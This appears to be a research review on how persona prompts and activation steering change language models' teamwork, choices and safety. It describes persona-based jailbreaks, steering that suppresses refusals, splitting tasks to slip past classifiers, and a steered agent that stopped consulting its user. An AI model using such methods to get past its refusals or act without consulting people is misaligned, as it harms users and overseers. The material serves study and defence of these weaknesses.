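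The prompt changed how the agents talked while coding. Disagreements rose from at most 2% of conversational moves to 45–51% in Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3. One Claude agent called a teammate an "incompetent fool". DeepSeek agents instead became curt, sending fewer messages and rarely disagreeing openly. Agents in all four models almost stopped acknowledging each other's contributions.

Another language model counted the milestones each team reached in coding and research. Bargaining was scored by how often the pair agreed on a price. The table also includes a neutrally worded version of the persona, which Keluskar and colleagues used as a control.

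| Task and model | No persona | Neutral wording | Hostile wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude | 12.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek | 12.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Research, Claude | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Research, DeepSeek | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
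| Bargaining, Claude | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| Bargaining, GPT-4o | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| Bargaining, DeepSeek | 18% | 7% | 0% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that coding results are protected from bad teamwork, because a program has to satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the agents writing it treat each other. GPT-4o's results fit this well, since it lost 14% of its coding milestones and 66% of its research milestones. The gap is smaller for Grok-3 (23% and 30%) and DeepSeek (27% and 40%), and Claude lost nothing in either kind of task. Only Grok-3's drop in coding was statistically significant, but with just five coding tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

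The paper also reports that hostility didn't lower code quality. That is weak evidence, because quality was already near the bottom of the five-point scale. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 1.0, the lowest possible score.

In bargaining, the hostile agents might have treated "uncooperative" as an order to refuse every deal. Keluskar and colleagues checked this by telling other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Claude agents with that instruction never moved from their opening offer, while hostile Claude agents moved from theirs in 36% of runs. Hostile GPT-4o agents moved in 90% of runs, almost as often as agents without a persona, but accepted a deal in only 1%. The persona therefore has a different effect from a flat ban on accepting, though it could still act as a looser instruction, such as to haggle without conceding anything.

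### Taking out the hostile words

"Unkind" and "harsh" describe low agreeableness, but they are also insults. The neutral version in the table uses the wording "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy". If the trait alone changed behavior, this wording should have had a similar effect.

The size of the drop that remained under neutral wording depended on the model and the task. In research, the neutral wording caused 23% of the drop that the hostile wording had caused in GPT-4o, but 89% in Grok-3 and 93% in DeepSeek. In bargaining, it caused between 58% and 68% in all three models. Hostile wording therefore explains most of GPT-4o's drop in research, but very little of the drop in the other two models.

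The neutral wording also had a different effect on what agents said. GPT-4o and Grok-3 agents expressed almost no disagreement when given this wording, even though it described them as skeptical of consensus. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that studies using negative adjectives may partly measure how models react to toxic language.

The control can't completely separate trait from wording, because the two prompts don't mean the same thing. A candid person can be generous, and the neutral prompt leaves out selfishness and distrust, which are part of low agreeableness. The neutral prompt also hints at how to behave, since an agent that is skeptical of consensus has a reason not to close a deal. A stronger test would use several versions of each prompt, neutral and hostile, with raters confirming that all of them describe equally disagreeable people.

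The sentence around an adjective can also matter. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) estimated the effects of single adjectives on five models, using the five most influential adjectives for each. Putting the adjective in a persona ("adopt the persona of an extremely {adjective} expert") generally weakened its effect, and reversed its direction in 9 of 25 cases. Some of these reversals may mean little because the original effect was close to zero. For example, the effect of "advanced" on DeepSeek-R1 went from −0.005 to 0.049.

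### Four explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a model is given Fitz and colleagues' prompt, which includes "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely careless", and then an ethics question: "I promised to collect my neighbor's son from school, but I stayed home to finish a film. Was that wrong?" The model answers no. This answer has at least four possible explanations, and each makes a different prediction about the model's other behavior.

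| Explanation | Why the model gives this answer | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition | It has become less careful and dutiful | It also does sloppy work on long tasks, however the prompt words the trait |
| Implied instruction | "Irresponsible" indicates which option to choose | The effect is large where an option fits the word and small elsewhere |
| Stereotype | It is playing a kind of person who would shrug this off | Choices change that have nothing to do with the words in the prompt |
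| General degradation | The odd prompt makes it worse at everything | Scores fall toward guessing, and desirable traits do similar harm |

General degradation alone doesn't easily explain GPT-4.1's results, because its score on the commonsense ethics questions was worse than guessing would produce.

Degradation may still matter in other models. Keluskar and colleagues also tested high and low conscientiousness and openness in coding, making six personas with the two for agreeableness. DeepSeek reached between 5.7 and 8.8 milestones with each of the six, including the desirable ones, compared with 10.7 without a persona in that comparison. Claude did better than its baseline with five of the six. There were few runs, and all six personas were compared with the same baseline, which may have been high by chance. Even so, adding persona text may have affected DeepSeek more than the trait the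 text described.

The same test also provides evidence against a general disposition. If the low-conscientiousness prompt made models careless in general, it should hurt them more in a long programming task than in a multiple-choice exam. But milestones went from 12.1 to 14.7 in Claude, 10.9 to 9.9 in GPT-4o and 14.4 to 14.8 in Grok-3, and none of these changes was significant. The evidence isn't decisive, because these prompts used "very" where Fitz and colleagues used "extremely", and the models were different.

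An implied instruction easily explains the ethics answer, because the prompt tells the model to respond in a way that matches the description, and only one of the two answers sounds irresponsible. It doesn't explain as well why GPT-4.1 did worse on general knowledge under the careless persona, but hardly any worse once Fitz and colleagues added hostile and anxious adjectives. A stereotype of someone unpleasant but clever would fit that result better.

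The best evidence for stereotypes comes from choices that no instruction covers. Ren and colleagues, whose simulated investors were swayed by the color of a brochure, also had models choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one for a user who likes or dislikes risk. They ran 477 test scenarios, some of which paired other traits and choices. When the prompt said the user had no preference about the unrelated choice, changing the user's main trait still moved that choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, this happened in at most 3.6%.

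Asking the models about the user's preferences would not have revealed the problem, because they correctly reported that the user had none. The researchers then blocked the models from using the risk description while comparing the options, by intervening in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. This cut the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%, but it also weakened the effect on choices that did involve risk. Both effects seem to use the same route through the model, so it may be hard to remove the unwanted one and keep the other.

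An association between boldness and bright things would predict these results, but a disposition toward risk or an instruction to take risks would not, because nothing in a risk persona mentions color. The ethics answer could come from an implied instruction, a stereotype or both. To separate them, an experimenter could replace the adjectives with a short life story about missed appointments and unpaid bills, with no trait words and no request to match a description. If the answers stayed just as bad, the stereotype would be the better explanation.

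### Why the studies disagree

The conflicting results become easier to understand when we compare what each persona could have changed.

| Persona and outcome | Type of persona | Do the words point to a choice? | Room for choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeable, bargaining | Antisocial | Yes | Wide | Agreement fell to 0–1% |
| Agreeable, bargaining | Desirable | Yes | Wide | Agreement rose in three models, about doubling in two |
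| Disagreeable, coding | Antisocial | Not directly | Limited by the program | Lower in three of four models, significantly in one |
| Agreeable, sycophancy | Desirable | Partly | Yes or no | Hardly any change |
| Self-regulated, card game | Desirable | No | One number | No reliable change |

Antisocial personas differ more from a model's default personality than agreeable ones do. The GPT models that Sakai and colleagues tested rated their own agreeableness at about 4.25 out of 5, so a prompt for maximum agreeableness can raise the score by only about 0.75 points, while a prompt for the minimum can lower it by about 3.25. Han and colleagues tested only changes in the desirable direction. Shah and colleagues tested both directions, with characters ranging from a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets to a therapist for victims of domestic abuse. They found a strong correlation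 between agreeableness and agreeing with users, which Han and colleagues' result would lead us to doubt.

Even when that correlation is strong, the difference in behavior can be small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.87, but the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users 9% of the time and the less agreeable half 1% of the time.

Desirable personas can also have large effects if the model's default behavior isn't already close to the persona's. A high-agreeableness persona raised the agreement rate in bargaining from 37% to 71% in GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% in Claude. Keluskar and colleagues write that only the GPT-4o increase was significant, but the margins of error they give for Claude with and without the persona don't overlap.

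The wording matters most when it comes close to naming the measured behavior. "Uncooperative" and "selfish" bear directly on whether to accept an offer, but "disciplined" gives little guidance on how many cards to turn over, since a disciplined player might turn over more or fewer than usual. Okada and colleagues likewise got a wider range of risk-taking from statements about risk than from Big Five descriptions. This explanation becomes circular if researchers decide that a prompt is close to the outcome after seeing that it worked. They could avoid this by having people rate the closeness of each prompt before running the experiment.

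Some tasks leave little room for a persona to change behavior. The card game's instructions told the model to maximize its points, and for any given deck some number of cards has the highest expected score. A model that looks for that number has no reason to change its answer because its persona is disciplined. The responders in Ferraz and colleagues' ultimatum game, who chose between 8 euros and nothing, were similarly hard to influence. An agent's position in a team also matters. In a small pilot by Keluskar and colleagues, GPT-4o research teams with one hostile agent reached 9.7 milestones when that agent was in the lead position and 4.2 when it was in the next position.

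Finally, models differ in how consistently they behave, though a consistent model is not necessarily hard to influence. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent. When it repeated a question as the same character, its answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with about 0.30 for the least consistent models.

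Changing the character affected all the models by similar amounts. The average standard deviation between characters was about 0.66 in the least affected model and 1.04 in the most affected. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines how steady a model is and that pre-training determines how much a persona moves it. The second inference is shaky because 15 models are too few to rule out differences between developers. The study also measured stated values, not conduct. Still, the results suggest that a developer who sees an agent give the same moral answer ten times learns very little about how it would answer with a different persona.

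## Can a persona be used to get past a model's refusals?

Developers train few behaviors as deliberately as refusing harmful requests, so a persona should change refusals less easily than it changes bargaining style. It could still weaken them in two situations. A company might write a character for its product and find that the character answers requests the model would decline without the persona. An attacker might invent a character for whom refusing would make no sense, which is a form of jailbreak, an input written to get a model past its refusals.

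By 2023, Deshpande and colleagues had found that ChatGPT could produce more toxic text when assigned a persona. Rusheb Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues had also shown that personas could serve as jailbreaks that carried over from one model to another.

### Everyday personas and harmful requests

*Persona Non Grata* is the most comprehensive test of personas that were not designed as attacks. Ten of its 25 personas set a single Big Five trait high or low, ten combine several traits, four represent the Dark Triad, and one is neutral. Each model received about 380 harmful requests in eight areas: medicine, finance and law, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination, and manipulation. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content classifier, labeled each response safe or unsafe.

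Attacks with persona prompts succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 32% on Gemma 3 27B, 25% on Qwen3.5-9B and 29% on Qwen3.5-27B, averaged over the 24 non-neutral personas. The table shows some of the personas.

| Persona (prompt only) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3% | 11% | 3% | 4% |
| High agreeableness | 3% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 4% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
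| "Calm Authority" | 15% | 48% | 37% | 44% |
| Low agreeableness | 11% | 21% | 41% | 48% |
| High neuroticism | 31% | 23% | 32% | 34% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41% | 42% | 35% | 47% |
| Psychopathy | 28% | 53% | 38% | 48% |

The neutral persona is the baseline (3.3% in Llama), but it isn't quite a no-persona condition because its prompt describes a helpful AI assistant with moderate traits. The sample prompts for other personas describe a person, and losing the word "assistant" might weaken refusals by itself. This seems to matter little in Llama and Gemma, where the agreeable persona was slightly safer than the baseline. In the two Qwen models, though, even the safest persona was about 2 points worse than the baseline.

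Low conscientiousness, which reduced GPT-4.1's truthfulness the most in Fitz and colleagues' tests, was the riskiest single trait in Llama and Gemma and the second riskiest in both Qwen models. This could be because a negligent character implies an instruction to neglect safety rules. High neuroticism also raised the rate of giving out dangerous information, to between 23% and 34%, though it is harder to see how an anxious character implies an instruction to do that.

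The most worrying result for product developers is the "Calm Authority" persona, which combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. A company might well want that character for a medical or financial assistant. The first two traits together were fairly safe, and so was low neuroticism alone (5% to 15%), but all three together reached 37% to 48% in three of the four models. Combinations can also be safer than their parts. In Qwen3.5-27B, low agreeableness alone gave 48%, but adding high conscientiousness and high extraversion to make a "Competitive Achiever" gave 12%.

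The personas for Machiavellianism and narcissism have identical trait profiles and differ only in wording. The narcissism persona was 11 points riskier than the Machiavellianism persona in Llama, but 11 points less risky in Gemma. A developer therefore can't work out a persona's risk from its traits alone, and has to test the exact wording on the model that will use it.

*Persona Non Grata* emphasizes that personas ranked similarly across models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96. The 0.96 correlation is between two sizes of Qwen3.5. Correlations between model families were 0.71 to 0.76, so results from one family can flag some personas as suspicious in another, but they can't show that a persona is safe there.

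Reasoning before answering did not prevent unsafe responses. With persona prompts alone, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, gave unsafe responses 21.5% and 23.3% of the time, while the standard models averaged 22% to 32% on the same ten personas. The reasoning models' overall averages were lower, at 17.9% and 15.2%, because they include a milder condition in which the prompt also contained example dialogues. Reasoning may help somewhat, but the study didn't test a non-reasoning version of either model.

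### A safe prompt and a dangerous vector

The method of assigning the persona mattered as much as the persona. These are the average attack success rates for each method:

| Model | Persona prompt | Prompt with harmless example dialogues | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

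Adding examples of the character in harmless conversations removed most of the risk in Llama and Gemma but little of it in Qwen. Steering was by far the most dangerous method in Llama and the least dangerous in both Qwen models.

Steering also changed which personas were dangerous in Llama. The conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted and the most dangerous when steered:

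| Persona in Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% |
| All Dark Triad traits | 31.3% | 66.2% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |

One objection is that steering might simply apply the persona more strongly than a prompt does. To test this, the researchers had another model rate how strongly each trait showed in replies to everyday questions. The steering strength that best matched the prompts was the one they were already using. They also tested five personas at several steering strengths. At the weakest, steering caused fewer unsafe responses overall than prompting, but the ranking of the personas by unsafe responses was still nearly the reverse of their ranking under prompting ($\rho = -0.90$).

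These checks are good evidence that the result for this one persona is real, but the evidence for a general reversal is weaker. Across all 24 personas in Llama, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37, which is not quite statistically significant, and in Gemma it was slightly positive. The controls don't include steering Llama in a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the 61.8% average comes from steering itself rather than the particular direction. The low rate for neuroticism does show that steering doesn't always have a large effect.

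The reversal also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, where the conscientious and agreeable persona reached 60.0%, the highest of the ten steered personas. The neutral condition in that experiment was already at 28.8%. QwQ showed no clear reversal and averaged 9.3%.

Anyone who can steer a model and wants harmful answers has simpler options than giving it a kind and dutiful persona. The practical danger is that a developer might steer an open model toward warmth or diligence after testing only the prompted version of the character.

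### The refusal direction

Steering a model toward a dutiful character can make it refuse less. The proposed explanation involves the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. This is a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether the model will refuse a request. Like a persona direction, it is an average difference between two sets of activations, here those for harmful and harmless requests. Pushing a model along the direction can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction can stop it from refusing harmful ones.

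If $\hat{v}$ is a persona direction and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, both scaled to length one, their cosine measures how much they overlap:

$$\cos\theta = \hat{v} \cdot \hat{r}$$

A value of 1 means a trait's direction and the refusal direction point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposites. In Llama, *Persona Non Grata* found values of −0.13 to −0.22 for conscientiousness, the most negative of the five traits. Only neuroticism had positive values, from 0.04 to 0.10. Steering Llama toward conscientiousness therefore also moves it slightly away from refusal.

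The geometry fits some of the differences between traits but not the overall rise in unsafe responses. Steering toward low conscientiousness reverses the vector, so it should make Llama refuse more, but the rate of unsafe responses rose from about 3% to 29.5%. In Qwen3.5-9B, each of the five trait vectors points toward or away from refusal as it does in Llama, yet steering toward high conscientiousness produced unsafe responses only 3.5% of the time. *Persona Non Grata* presents the geometry as a partial explanation for one model, which is all these results support.

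Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested the connection more directly by steering two small models toward a "compliant" persona. This persona is much closer to an attack, because being compliant nearly means not refusing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.4% of 313 harmful requests without steering and 1.6% with it. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

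Zhong and Li then tried to find where in the model's processing the persona acts. Adding the refusal direction at an early stage left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, but adding it at a late stage restored the rate to between 43% and 66%. The researchers conclude that the model still produces a signal to refuse, but the persona blocks it before it reaches the output.

Removing the persona direction at the same point where the researchers had just added it restored refusals to 96.8%, but that mostly undoes the steering. Removing it slightly later restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there restored none. The later removal is better evidence that the persona direction itself was suppressing refusal.

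If the signal does survive, a monitor that reads a model's earlier activations might recognize a harmful request even after a persona has stopped the model from refusing it. Zhong and Li didn't build such a monitor, and they studied only two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also found that the compliant direction hardly overlaps with Lu and colleagues' assistant axis (cosines of 0.10 and 0.13), so keeping a model close to its default character along that axis might not prevent this failure.

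### What counts as a successful attack

Llama's refusals almost disappeared under the compliant persona, but most of its answers were useless. Zhong and Li sorted the responses into refusals, real compliance and "degenerate" output, which was incoherent or leaked only fragments of an answer. Only 42.2% were real compliance, and 56.2% were degenerate. The apparent success of the attack depends heavily on the measure:

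| Measure of the same Llama responses | Rate |
|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 98.4% |
| Really complied | 42.2% |
| Unsafe according to Llama Guard | 41.9% |
| Successful according to StrongREJECT, a grader of harmful content | 7.0% |

Combining the compliant persona with the early refusal direction produced an even wider gap. Llama Guard marked 98.1% of those responses unsafe, StrongREJECT counted 0.8% as successful attacks, and a separate score for leaked information was close to zero.

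*Persona Non Grata* relied on Llama Guard for its main results. Its checks on the labels were reasonable, and Llama Guard's labels matched the majority label from three automated judges on 90.5% of a sample of 1,500 responses. But these checks don't show whether anyone could use the responses labeled unsafe. A careless character's flippant answer to a medical question, for example, may be unsafe without revealing anything dangerous. In the study's breakdown of failures, 38% of the violence responses labeled unsafe were refusals. The steered conscientious persona is a clearer case of a persona getting past refusals, because its unsafe answers were coherent and on topic.

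The three-way count has problems too. Before any steering, 25.9% of Qwen's responses were degenerate, so steering can't be blamed for every response in that category. Zhong and Li also cut off each response at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, which is short for judging whether a set of instructions would work.

Searching for refusal phrases can cause the opposite error. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of successful attacks on a recent Claude model. About a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but usually went on to supply what the attacker wanted. Software that checked only the opening could have counted many of them as safe.

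Evaluators should count useless answers from jailbroken models separately, but defenders shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making answers useless. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

Including harmless requests in a test also helps show how a persona weakens refusal. The persona could make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could make the model readier to answer everything. An attack success rate can't separate these effects, because it covers only harmful requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly make models readier to answer. The two problems call for different remedies, and firmer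 instructions may be enough to restore refusals if the model can still tell the requests apart.

### Role-play attacks on commercial models

Most of the personas above were tested on small open models. *PersonaHate* (2026) compares direct requests with persona prompts on three commercial models, all of them now old. The project generates hateful text as training data for hate-speech research. Each model received 3,400 prompts of each kind, covering 100 personas and 34 identity groups.

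| Model | Refused direct requests | Refused with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0% | 87.7% |

The same technique got past most of GPT-4o mini's refusals but only about an eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's. These counts come from a search for refusal phrases, so they don't measure how many of the remaining responses were hateful.

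Franco tested three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests and several kinds of automated attack. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful. In one set of attacks, only 15.5% of the apparent successes met this standard.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
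|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting, guided by the model's responses | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Well-known role-play scripts therefore appear nearly useless against these models, although the first row combines role-play with other fixed tricks such as encoding the request. Role-play can still work, because it is also one of the strategies available in the persuasive rewordings, where an attacking model writes a new justification for each request. Franco attributes the successes to a plausible context for the request, not to disguised wording. On this evidence, a character may help an attacker by supplying a reason for the request, even when the model isn't absorbed in the role.

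Newer models were not always harder to persuade. A single rewording got past Fable 5.1's refusals far more often than Fable 5's. Part of the difference may come from Franco's use of a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44% of the prompts in the persuasion and tree-search attacks, but the gap in persuasion is similar when only answered prompts are counted (0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1).

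Developers' own reports contain less about personas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Policy experts who reviewed long conversations found the model slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist character when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noted a similar weakness in Opus 5 with fiction and role-play. The reviewers write that these patterns were not pervasive, but the card gives no separate rate for them.

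OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognize them. The card describes the prompts by area of risk (biology, violence and cybersecurity), so it doesn't show how well Astra resists role-play. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

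None of these tests measures how everyday personas affect safety, the question raised in *Persona Non Grata*. They put the character in a user's request as part of the attack, while a product persona is in the system prompt and applies to every request, including plainly worded ones. Good results on one kind of test may not carry over to the other. *aiXamine* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a score of 99.46 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, ahead of Claude 4.5 (98.46) and GPT-5 (90.21), but Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe responses to 29% of harmful requests under the Big Five personas. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but a high jailbreak score is not enough to show that a model is safe with every persona.

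Frontier models might resist everyday personas much better than Qwen does. Testing the 25 personas on them would be easy, since the prompts are short and most of the requests come from public benchmarks.

### Defenses that don't depend on the character

A system prompt can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, which includes safety instructions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that safety instructions also helped Opus 5.

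A developer who builds a product through the API and writes only a persona doesn't get those instructions, so the persona is added to the weaker of the two safety baselines. Adding explicit safety rules to the character description is an easy precaution, although the system card doesn't report whether such rules still work with a risky persona.

Companies also run classifiers, separate models that check requests and responses and block dangerous ones. Anthropic uses them with Fable 5 against cybersecurity misuse. A persona prompt assigns a character to the main model but not to the classifier, so a classifier should be less vulnerable to role-play. The tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models described above mostly left out these safeguards, so they probably overstate how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

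Outside testers have had little success against the full system. Anthropic reports that the security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. The partial successes came mostly from splitting a task into pieces that each looked harmless and having a weaker model assemble the attack. That method needs no persona, and a classifier that sees one piece at a time would have trouble stopping it.

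These protections are part of the company's service, not the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open model can run it with any persona and no classifier, and would get roughly the results reported for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

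## Can a persona make a model safer?

Safety rules and classifiers can protect a product whatever persona it has. A persona that is more careful than the default assistant could add some protection. Researchers have tried to create such personas with prompts, activation steering and further training.

### A safety monitor in the system prompt

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 persona prompts on six open models. Eight of the prompts described experts, such as a mathematician, and four described a way of behaving. One of these four, the "Safety Monitor", raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. The percentages fit a set of 79 requests, which would mean the model refused about 14 more. The shortest version of the Safety Monitor prompt raised the refusal rate by half as much.

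The table gives average refusal rates on three safety benchmarks, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model and measure | No persona | Average of all 12 personas | Persona matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
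| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

Refusals rose only with the matched persona, so the gain came from what the prompt described, not the extra text. Knowledge scores fell with almost any persona. Llama's drop may be partly an artifact, because its score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores below chance may be giving answers the scoring software can't read.

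Hu and colleagues explain the split by when a model learns each ability. It learns facts in pre-training, but learns to refuse requests and follow persona prompts in post-training. Two models that other developers had retrained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with this explanation. They refused almost nothing with or without a persona, apparently because the retraining had erased their safety training. So while a persona prompt can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, it probably can't produce refusals in a model that lacks that tendency.

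The study reports how often the models refused harmful requests, but not harmless ones. We therefore can't tell whether the Safety Monitor also made them refuse more harmless requests, which would make them less useful.

Hu and colleagues also tried to keep the benefit without losing accuracy. Their system, PRISM, trains a small add-on to imitate the personas' better answers, plus a gate that turns the add-on on or off for each request. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, but its refusal rate rose only to 63.7%, about half the increase the persona prompt produced. Llama's refusal rate didn't change.

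### Medical personas

A professional persona can help in one setting and do harm in another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "You are an ED physician" (a doctor in an emergency department), to the system prompts of five medical models. The models read each patient's details and chose whether the patient should stay at home, get routine care or get emergency care. The test covered 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases.

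Emergency doctor and nurse personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency patients and lowered it by about 10 on the routine cases. A general tendency to send people to hospital would produce both results, without making the model any better at telling urgent cases from minor ones. Abdullahi and colleagues similarly describe the persona as a "behavioral prior" that suits some contexts.

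They also told the emergency doctor to be bold or cautious. HuatuoGPT-72B chose the most urgent label slightly more often as a cautious doctor (72% of cases) than as a bold one (69%), but MedGemma-27B chose it more often as a bold doctor. "Cautious" is ambiguous, since a cautious doctor might send a patient to hospital just in case or might avoid rushing into treatment. Developers who want a model to err toward sending patients to hospital would do better to tell it that directly.

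Three language models used as judges preferred the medical personas' answers in safety-critical cases. Three clinicians who compared a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which were safe (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about reasoning quality. The apparent safety gain therefore has clearer support from the automated judges than from the clinicians.

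### Does a persona beat a plain instruction?

Neither study compared its persona with an instruction that states the wanted behavior, such as "Refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm." Other experiments suggest that such an instruction would work about as well. In *The Shadow Self*, a general safety instruction reduced harmful actions as much as a risk-averse persona did. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of teams of clinical agents, cites a finding that persona effects carry over from one story to another only when the description's words map onto actions.

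In principle, a character could still help where no rule applies, because a model can base its response on what a careful person would do. None of these experiments tests that. An instruction is also easier to check than a character and less likely to bring in unrelated associations, such as the bold investors' preference for bright brochures.

Persona prompts also tend to lose their effect over time. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with assigned personas drifted back toward their default behavior during long conversations. They drifted less when the conversation kept addressing the character, as in role-play, than when the user wanted to complete a task. Agents mostly work on tasks, so a safety persona might fade just as a long task reaches its riskier steps. A dangerous persona would fade too, and the study found that safety sometimes improved as this happened. Testing only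 a model's first reply is therefore a poor way to predict its behavior late in a conversation.

### Persona vectors

Activation steering adds its vector at every step, so it doesn't depend on the model still attending to a description written many pages earlier. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering directions built from a description of a trait such as sycophancy. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of that work, developers can use the vectors to monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction, to steer the model away from the trait, and to prevent an unwanted change of character by steering during training.

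Personality vectors seem more dependable for monitoring a model than for steering it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found Big Five vectors useful for detecting traits, but explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering. A model steered toward honesty might therefore behave dishonestly if a user describes it as a liar.

Steering also has little room to strengthen a model's good traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two open models toward 53 traits and measured how much more strongly each trait showed. In the smaller model, the score rose by 42.3 points for "hyperbolic" and 40.8 for "impolite", but fell slightly for "respectful" (−1.6) and "dependable" (−0.5). Post-training had presumably already made the model about as respectful as it could be. Steering mostly brings out behavior that post-training had suppressed.

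Steering can be counterproductive in an agent with tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. The table shows how three of these vectors changed the agent's tool use.

| Steering | Tool calls | Asked the user | Searched the web | Ran code |
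|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Autonomy | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Tool use | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| Deference | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% |

With the deference vector, the agent consulted the user about 14 times, compared with about 52 times without steering, and it began to run code. All five vectors mainly increased autonomy and decreased deference. The risk calibration vector moved the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but risk calibration itself by only 0.40. The paper concludes that the vectors share one underlying "agency" disposition. The result comes from a single model, but a developer who steered that model for deference would have made it consult people less, and would have missed this without checking its tool calls.

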